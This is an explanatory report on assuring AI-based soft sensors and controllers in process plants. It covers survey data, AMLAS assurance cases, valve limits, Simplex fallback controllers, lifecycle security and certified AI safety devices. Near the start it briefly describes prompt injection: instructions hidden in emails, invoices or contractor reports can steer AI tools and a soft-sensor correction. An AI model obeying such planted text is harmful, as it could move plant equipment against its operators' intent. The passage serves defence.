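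The FBI recommends that organisations isolate affected systems automatically, because an AI-driven attack moves faster than people can respond. If the column's supervisory system were isolated this way, the purity estimate would stop arriving without warning. The controller would have to detect this and switch to its fixed bottom temperature by itself.

The FBI also recommends that internal AI tools that read untrusted outside material be unable to change system settings without human approval, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or an invoice. ROAM, the method that corrects a soft sensor using shift logs and maintenance reports, carries a similar risk. If nobody reads a contractor's report before it goes into ROAM, text from outside the company can influence an estimate that moves the steam valve. A cap on the correction limits the damage, but an engineer should also read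 the report first.

### What operators report in surveys

Only surveys have tried to measure on a large scale how well plants could cope with such an attack. The most detailed is the annual survey by the SANS Institute, which sells security training. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) and *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) report the 2026 results, and *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (SANS Institute, 2025) covers the previous year's. Two vendors' press releases give further figures: Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) and Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has* affected their operations.

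| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANS 2026, practitioners | 696 industrial security professionals | Seven vendors, including Claroty, Dragos and Fortinet | Could critical processes sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours? | 15% fully, 34% partially, 40% did not know |
| SANS 2026, leaders | Senior security executives; SANS does not give the number | The same survey programme | How would operations fare if the office IT were fully compromised? | 38% would continue indefinitely on isolated systems, 62% for a time on manual controls |
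| Takepoint 2026 | Companies with industrial control systems | Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, with Industrial Cyber | Do you use AI for OT cybersecurity, or are you evaluating, piloting or planning it? | 87.7% yes |
| Claroty 2026 | 2,000 business and technology leaders | Claroty | Has a cyberattack affected your operational environment in the past 12 months? | 58% yes |

Others quote the 15 percent figure most often, but it rises to a quarter among practitioners who gave a definite answer. Both figures reflect what practitioners believe about their plants, and few have tested those beliefs. Only 29 percent of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16 percent have never formally tested them.

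The SANS question also describes a more severe loss than the failure of an AI-driven sensor. If a column loses only its purity estimate, operators still have its controllers and screens and can hold a temperature instead. Presumably, far more than 15 percent of plants could do that for two days. The question fits an attack that disables the whole supervisory level, including both the soft sensor and the screens that would show its failure.

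The executives were much more confident than the practitioners, and none of the executives who answered expected production to halt. The two groups answered different questions, since a plant can lose its office IT and keep its control system, but the gap is still worrying because only 14 percent of the executives reported routine technical testing. Plant managers and frontline operators had to attend the exercises in 58 percent of the executives' programmes, compared with 83 percent for office IT security, although the operators would have to run the plant by hand.

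The share of respondents reporting a security incident rose from 22 percent in 2025 to 34 percent in 2026. The survey had more than 330 respondents in the first year and 696 in the second, so chance probably doesn't explain a rise this large, but a different mix of respondents could.

The reported slowdown in detection is less certain. In 2026 respondents discovered 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours. Zorz and Hinton put the earlier figure at more than half, but SANS put it at nearly half in its 2025 announcement. About 73 people reported an incident in 2025, so a fall from 49 to 41 percent could be due to chance. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, also reports that the share of respondents mentioning an effect on safety rose from 8 to 13 percent. If that is a share of those with an incident, the 2025 figure represents about six people.

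The vendors' figures warrant more skepticism. Claroty sells protection for industrial equipment, and its 58 percent is far above the 34 percent in the SANS survey, which Claroty also helped pay for. But Claroty's own survey included business leaders as well as technical staff and covered a broader class of equipment than industrial control systems, so both figures may be accurate. A waterworks can't simply pick one of them to estimate its own risk.

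Takepoint's 87.7 percent includes companies that are only planning to use AI. Only 7.9 percent had deployed it for more than one purpose in OT security. SANS found that 33 percent of its respondents were deploying AI or automation tools to make up for staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies. All these figures concern AI used for security, not soft sensors or learned controllers, so they don't show how many plants depend on a model to measure or control a process.

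Only 13 percent of SANS's respondents had full visibility across office and industrial networks. Dedicated industrial detection platforms found 38 percent of the incidents, more than any other method, though several of the survey's sponsors sell such platforms. Human operators noticed 20 percent, a large share for people whose job is to run the plant. This is a reason to be careful with automation that leaves them less practised at recognising problems.

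Plants also depend on a few people and suppliers. In the SANS survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at serious risk. If their main automation vendor disappeared, 58 percent said they would have to shut down or would be unable to operate within a year. A soft sensor can add to both dependencies, because often only one engineer knows why the model's inputs were chosen and only the supplier can retrain it.

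## How operators build the case for relying on a device

If only one engineer knows why a soft sensor uses certain inputs, nobody else can judge whether the plant should still rely on it. An assurance case puts that reasoning in writing. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines an assurance case as a structured, auditable collection of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety and security.

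The engineers begin with a claim that could turn out to be false, for example that no wrong purity estimate can overpressure the distillation column. Their evidence might be a test in which they forced the estimate to its lowest possible value and the steam valve stopped at its limit. In the argument, they explain why that test supports the claim. Defeaters are known reasons why the claim may still be false. For instance, someone may have fitted a larger steam valve since the test.

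Engineers often draw a large case as a tree. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual notation, in which engineers split the main claim into smaller ones until a test or record can support each directly. They record the assumptions behind every claim, so when the refinery changes its feed, staff can see which claims relied on the old feed.

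### Building the case with AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building such a case for a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and supplies a template argument for each. The method focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and finish training before they go into service, so it suits soft sensors. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to learned controllers. The full process is substantial. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a model that recognises pedestrians for an emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of evidence.

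The column's engineers start with the hazard analysis to set the scope of the case. The pressure trip's target assumes one demand in ten years, so the soft sensor must not push the total demand rate above that. AMLAS permits lighter requirements on the model where conventional equipment provides redundancy. If fixed limits on the steam valve prevent a wrong estimate from causing overpressure, the remaining requirements on the model mainly concern product quality.

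**Requirements.** The engineers then turn this duty into figures they can test. They might require the estimate to stay within 0.2 percentage points of the laboratory value in 95 percent of samples. AMLAS also calls for a robustness requirement. For example, the software might have to reject the estimate within 30 minutes if a thermometer stuck at one reading makes it wrong by 0.6 points. A limit on average error would not be enough, because errors differ in their consequences. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car misreading a 40 mph sign, where reading it as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. On the column, an estimate that is too low leads to extra steam use and one that is too high lets impure product ship, so each direction needs its own limit.

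AMLAS's criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. In one medical dataset that Hawkins and colleagues cite, 93.6 percent of the patients were male, although the model would be used for both sexes. A soft sensor has the same problem if nearly all its laboratory values come from full-load operation. Accuracy matters as much. In another medical example, the same model made 30 percent fewer errors when three specialists settled each label together instead of voting. For a soft sensor, the laboratory could similarly analyse doubtful samples twice.

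Engineers must also divide the data into three separate sets, for training, the developers' own tests and final verification. This is difficult with 181 laboratory values. If they reserve 36 for verification and the model passes on all of them, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails on fewer than 8 percent of samples. To show with the same confidence that the model meets the 95 percent requirement, they need 59 samples without a failure, which would take almost eight months to collect at one every four days. Taking three samples a day would shorten this to three weeks, but the samples would all come from one season and probably one kind of feed.

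During training, the developers record why they chose the model, its inputs and its settings, so that later engineers can find out, for example, why the formula uses the bottom pressure.

In **verification**, people independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have never seen. Average results can hide isolated failures. For example, Hawkins and colleagues describe a network for estimating stopping distances that works across its range except at three points. The testers would need more data around those points.

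Operators can prove some properties of a model instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. A linear formula with three inputs reaches its highest and lowest outputs at the corners of the permitted input range, so eight calculations give the output limits for every permitted combination. Proving properties of neural networks requires special solver programs, which researchers have used on a collision-avoidance network for drones. Such a proof covers only the model's calculations and cannot show that the calculated purity matches the actual purity of the liquid in the pipe.

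Finally, the engineers deploy the model in the real control system, where they test it and record its errors. On the column, the estimate could appear on the operator's screen for several months before the controller acts on it.

The resulting case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is within 0.2 points of the laboratory value in 95 percent of samples | 59 later samples without a failure | Four or more misses among a quarter's 23 samples |
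| The test data cover the conditions in which the controller uses the estimate | Records of feed, load, season and operating mode | The controller accepts an estimate in an untested combination of conditions |
| The software rejects estimates that a faulty instrument has badly distorted | Tests with frozen, drifting and missing inputs | A fault that shifts the estimate by 0.6 points for more than 30 minutes |
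| No estimate can move the steam beyond its limits | Tests with the estimate forced to both extremes | One movement beyond a limit |
| The simple controller can take over in time | Switching tests at low, medium and high load | The pressure reaches the trip limit during a test |
| The trip works whatever the model does | Wiring diagrams, and trip tests with the model's computer off | Any shared transmitter, valve or data link |
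| Nobody can change the model without approval | Signatures and access records | A running file that differs from the approved one |

The engineers should fill in the last column before they see the results, because they may be tempted to call the sample unrepresentative after a failure. The limit of four misses allows for chance. A model that meets the requirement exactly has a 2.6 percent chance of missing that often in a quarter.

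When the refinery documents the trip's independence, it finds a fault in the column's design. The trip has its own transmitter and circuit, but it closes the same steam valve that the controller moves. If that valve sticks open, it causes the overpressure and keeps the trip from shutting off the steam. The refinery has to install a separate shut-off valve before it can claim that the trip is independent.

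AMLAS organises such reasoning but does not set specific thresholds. Its guidance calls for independence "proportionate to the criticality" of the model, but engineers must decide whether a colleague is independent enough.

### Limits on the steam valve

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that good design, testing and verification complement each other, but none alone can guarantee that a learned system will encounter only conditions its developers foresaw. Plants therefore also need equipment that limits the effects of a wrong output while the process is running.

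Suppose the column normally uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour and its condenser can handle the vapour from 11. The engineers let the purity controller set the steam flow anywhere between 9.5 and 10.5 tonnes an hour, but change it by no more than 0.1 tonnes an hour every ten minutes. If the purity estimate is badly wrong, the flow then takes 50 minutes to rise from its normal rate to the upper limit, which is still within the condenser's capacity.

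On a hot day the condenser may handle only 10.4 tonnes, so the fixed limit no longer protects the column. The limit should therefore fall as the cooling water warms. It should also fall with the feed rate, since a column at 80 percent load needs less steam. Each adjustment relies on another instrument, which the engineers have to include in the case.

The limits belong in the local controller, where an intruder who takes over the supervisory system cannot simply edit them. The controller must stop accumulating error while a limit holds the valve. Otherwise the valve stays at the limit long after the estimate has recovered.

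### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture goes further than a limit by replacing the controller. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to Sha in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. The paper describes three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

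On the column, the purity controller is the unproven one. The safe controller holds the bottom temperature at a fixed value and cuts the steam when the pressure gets high. A second copy of the purity model could not serve as the safe controller.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose the pressure can rise by 0.05 bar a minute, the monitor needs one minute to decide, and the column takes five minutes to respond to less steam. The pressure could rise another 0.3 bar in those six minutes. If the trip acts at 6.0 bar, the monitor must switch at 5.7 bar or below.

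Specialists disagree about how much of this must be proved beforehand. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school demands thorough verification of the safe backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, while another makes no assumptions about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second view and replaces prior proof of the backup with checks during operation. In its simulations, F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

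For the column, thorough verification in advance is easier than checking during operation. Engineers have long experience with temperature control, whereas checks during operation would need a fast and accurate model of how the column's pressure changes.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Their version returns control to the learned controller when it is safe to do so, and retrains that controller in the meantime. Refinery operators would want control handed back, since a brief disturbance should not lead to weeks of less efficient running. Retraining during operation is much harder to accept, because it would replace the model that the engineers had verified.

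A pressure monitor also cannot tell whether the product is pure. Catching an estimate that reads too high takes a second measurement of purity.

### A worked fallback

The second measurement should use a different physical principle. A density meter on the bottom product would suit the column, because a trace of the light component lowers the liquid's density. The meter does not use the column's temperatures or flows, so a faulty thermometer cannot cause the same error in both the meter and the soft sensor.

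Suppose the soft sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points and the density meter's is 0.06. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.06^2} = 0.10$$

The software compares them every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. Random error alone exceeds a threshold of 0.3 points in 0.27 percent of checks, which would switch the column to its fallback every two or three days.

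Requiring three exceedances in a row seems to solve this. If the errors were independent from one check to the next, a false switch would happen once in about 970 years. But a soft sensor's errors tend to last for hours. Let $p$ be the chance that a check exceeds the threshold and $q$ the chance that the next one does too. New runs of at least three then begin at a rate of

$$p\,(1-q)\,q^2$$

per check. If $q$ is 0.5, the column switches falsely every three weeks. Raising the threshold to 0.4 points reduces $p$ to 0.0063 percent and gives one false switch in 2.4 years.

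| Rule | False switches if errors are independent | False switches if $q$ is 0.5 | Time to detect an error of 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check above 0.3 | Every 2.6 days | Every 5 days | Up to 10 minutes |
| Three checks above 0.3 | Every 970 years | Every 3 weeks | 20 to 30 minutes |
| One check above 0.4 | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Usually up to 10 minutes |
| Three checks above 0.4 | Practically never | Every 2.4 years | Usually 20 to 30 minutes |

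The engineers should therefore measure how long errors last before they choose a rule. Here they would probably choose the rule of three checks above 0.4 points. In the half hour before the switch, an estimate that is too low can add at most 0.3 tonnes of steam an hour, which the condenser can handle. If the estimate is too high, the column may make 30 tonnes of doubtful product, which the refinery can hold in a tank until the laboratory has tested it. A lasting error of 0.2 points is harder to catch. It would trigger the rule after two or three days on average if $q$ is still 0.5, but only after more than a year and a half if the errors are independent, so the laboratory still has to look for it.

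The comparison does not show whether the soft sensor or the density meter is wrong, but this does not matter for the switch to the fallback, which uses neither. However, if the soft sensor failed because the bottom thermometer reads two degrees low, a fallback that relies on the same thermometer will add steam to correct a temperature that was right. The fallback therefore needs its own thermometer, and the staff should compare the two thermometers regularly.

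The safe controller should start from the valve's current position so that the switch does not disturb the column. Control should return to the soft sensor only after the disagreement has stayed small for, say, two hours and an operator has looked for the cause. Without this delay, control could switch back and forth repeatedly.

### Security over the device's life

An attacker who can change the threshold, the model or both purity readings can defeat this fallback, so the case also needs evidence about the device's security from delivery to retirement.

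Authenticating a sensor's readings takes processor time and can delay urgent messages, as Ranjbar and colleagues explain for cars. They describe a system, SEDAN, that adjusts the protection of each message to its importance. It met every safety-critical deadline on data from a Chevrolet Camaro. A column whose temperature is read once a second leaves far more time for authentication. Old equipment is the greater obstacle, because a transmitter that sends a plain electrical current cannot sign its readings. The plant has to protect the transmitter's cable and cabinet instead.

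The instrument should reject firmware that its maker hasn't signed, and the soft sensor's computer should reject any model that the refinery hasn't signed. The model's signature has to cover everything that affects the estimate, including the units, the permitted input ranges and the limit on bias correction. If it covers only the coefficients, an intruder can still distort the estimate by changing the scale of a temperature input.

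CISA recommends that buyers obtain a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. For the soft sensor, the refinery's inventory should also include the model's version, its training data, and every controller and report that uses its output. When a supplier announces a flaw in a software library, staff can find the affected devices in minutes.

**Connections.** CISA suggests sending data out by one-way transfer through a staging area that the plant audits, without allowing standing access back in. To bring in a retrained model, an engineer can carry the signed file to an isolated computer, check it there and install it during a supervised change.

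**Retraining.** One person should prepare the new model and another approve it, using laboratory records that neither can alter. The new model can then run alongside the old one without controlling the valve. Collecting 20 laboratory values for comparison would take 80 days at the usual rate, or 10 days at two samples a day.

The refinery needs an offline copy of the last approved model and its settings, and should practise restoring it. A restored model may be genuine but inaccurate because the process has drifted since the model was approved. If someone corrupted the training data months ago, the latest copy may also be corrupted. It is safer to keep several versions, each with its training data, and to run on the fixed temperature until fresh samples confirm that the restored model is accurate.

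Investigators must also be able to tell who or what moved the valve. CISA advises logging the AI's actions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines. After an unexplained rise in steam, the log would show whether the command came from the model, an operator or somebody using a stolen password.

### What an operator can notice

CISA wants operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices them. In the column, a person may have too little time to act even after an alarm. If the alarm sounds at 5.7 bar and the pressure rises at its fastest rate, the trip acts six minutes later. The column takes five minutes to respond to a cut in steam, so an assurance case should not rely on a person to read the alarm, find the cause and act in the one minute left.

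When a purity estimate is wrong, the operator has plenty of time to notice but almost no information to go on. The screen shows the product on target, and steam rises by only 3 percent in half an hour, which a change in feed could also explain. Staff at Buncefield missed a much plainer sign, a level reading that had frozen.

Asking a person to approve every steam movement would not help much either. At one movement every ten minutes, the operator would face 48 requests in an eight-hour shift, nearly all of them harmless. People tend to accept what a reliable system proposes. This is called automation bias, and AMLAS tells engineers to consider it before they rely on human oversight. The operator's attention is better reserved for rare decisions, such as whether to install a new model or return to the soft sensor after a fallback.

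The number of alarms matters for the same reason. CISA advises comparing the rate of false alarms with the rate of real faults. Suppose the soft sensor has one serious fault every two years. If three checks above 0.3 points triggered a switch, the column would switch falsely about 18 times a year, and 97 percent of switches would be false. Operators would soon learn to override them. If the threshold were 0.4 points, fewer than half would be false, and each switch would be worth investigating.

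Human judgement is an imperfect benchmark for a device. Hawkins and colleagues cite an experiment in which eight eye specialists and a machine-learning model sorted the same retinal cases by urgency. The model put urgent cases in the routine group 13 times, and one of the specialists did so 20 times. The specialists also had a defined question and a case to examine, so their task was easier than noticing during a quiet night shift that a reading on the screen has become wrong.

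A refinery can test its operators on a training simulator. The instructor falsifies the purity estimate without warning and records whether the operator notices, how long it takes, and whether the operator can then control the column by hand. To show with 95 percent confidence that the staff fail less often than the one time in ten that HSE assumes, the refinery would need 29 drills without a failure, spread over different people and faults. The result would still be optimistic if operators expect faults in a simulator.

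The same drills help operators keep their manual skills. CISA also recommends training people to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. On the column, an operator could read a local gauge or draw a sample before trusting either purity figure.

### Whether explanations are enough

Some engineers prefer interpretable models, and there is a good case for using them in soft sensors. With a three-input formula, the screen can show how much each input adds to the estimate. For example, a formula might raise the estimated impurity by 0.1 points for each degree the bottom temperature falls. If the thermometer then reads two degrees low, the display shows an extra 0.2 points from temperature, and the technician knows to check the thermometer first.

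But the display would look the same if the column really were two degrees colder, because it shows how the model reached its estimate and provides no evidence that the thermometer is right. With complex models, an explanation method may also divide influence on the estimate almost arbitrarily among temperatures that rise and fall together. CISA encourages operators to explore explanation tools but calls it an open question whether they are adequate for OT.

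CISA distinguishes explaining a single decision from transparency about how a system was built and how it works. Transparency is probably more useful for an assurance case, because the refinery can check which data trained the model and what range the tests covered. A plausible explanation may make an operator more confident in a wrong estimate.

Engineers should test whether explanations help operators. For a medical system that marks the regions of a retinal image, Hawkins and colleagues suggest showing clinicians the marked image without the diagnosis, to see whether they can interpret it. The refinery could show operators a set of past and simulated faults, half of them with the contribution display, and compare how often they identify the faulty instrument with and without it. If the display makes no difference, the engineers should leave it out of the case for relying on the device.

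### AI devices with a safety certificate

A plant can also buy a device that an outside body has already certified, and at least one kind with a neural network has been on sale for many years. One example is the FL4000H, a flame detector for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. According to the maker's brochure, General Monitors' *FL4000H Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detector* (2017), several infrared sensors monitor an area up to 70 metres away, and a neural network classifies the radiation as coming from a flame or from something harmless, such as welding.

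FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024), first issued in April 2009, certifies the detector for safety functions up to SIL 3. It applies to a single detector whose safety function is seldom needed, with a proof test every 90 days and repairs within four hours. It covers only the analog output, so a plant that takes the alarm from the digital connection cannot rely on the certificate.

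The certified PFD is 0.000024. The failure rates on the certificate reproduce this figure. Dangerous faults that the detector cannot find itself occur at $1.28 \times 10^{-8}$ an hour and last on average half a test interval, or 1,080 hours. Those that it can find occur at $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ an hour and last four hours:

$$1.28 \times 10^{-8} \times 1080 + 2.5 \times 10^{-6} \times 4 \approx 0.000024$$

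The certified probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.000024 covers only hardware faults, so it excludes cases where a working detector's neural network mistakes a fire for welding. If that happened in one fire in 1,000, the true PFD would be about 40 times the certified one. To demonstrate the certified figure with real fires, the detector would have to detect about 125,000 of them without a miss.

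FM's certificate also covers the software part of IEC 61508, but that part gives no failure rate for software errors, and the certificate does not mention the neural network. A plant can use the PFD for the electronics, but has to show separately that the detector recognises the fires the plant expects and has a clear view of them. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) also says that technicians must confirm after a power interruption that the sensitivity setting has not changed.

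A more recent example is NeuraSafe, a camera-based safety sensor from the Czech company Invanta. It recognises people in a danger zone around presses, crushers or robots, and can stop the machine or prevent it from starting. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the sensor had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of the standard. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade weekly, reports that the certificate came from TÜV, a group of inspection companies with German roots, and calls it the first in the world for an AI-based safety sensor. The flame detector's certificate is 16 years older, so the claim can be true only in a narrower sense, such as for cameras.

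SIL 1, the least demanding level, allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours if the machine needs the protection often. Invanta does not state in its announcement whether the certificate assumes frequent use of the protection, how often the camera misses a person, or what lighting and clothing the assessors tested it with. The certificate should not be taken to cover NeuraSmart, a cheaper system that Invanta offers as a complement.

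Assessors have had little common guidance on such questions. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* observes that existing standards mainly apply conventional software requirements to AI and give limited advice on which models are suitable, how to reduce their errors, or how to measure safety. Two assessors could therefore accept quite different evidence for the same level. A buyer should ask for the assessment report as well as the certificate, and check which model version the report covers, how many missed detections the tests allowed, and whether a software update would require a new assessment.
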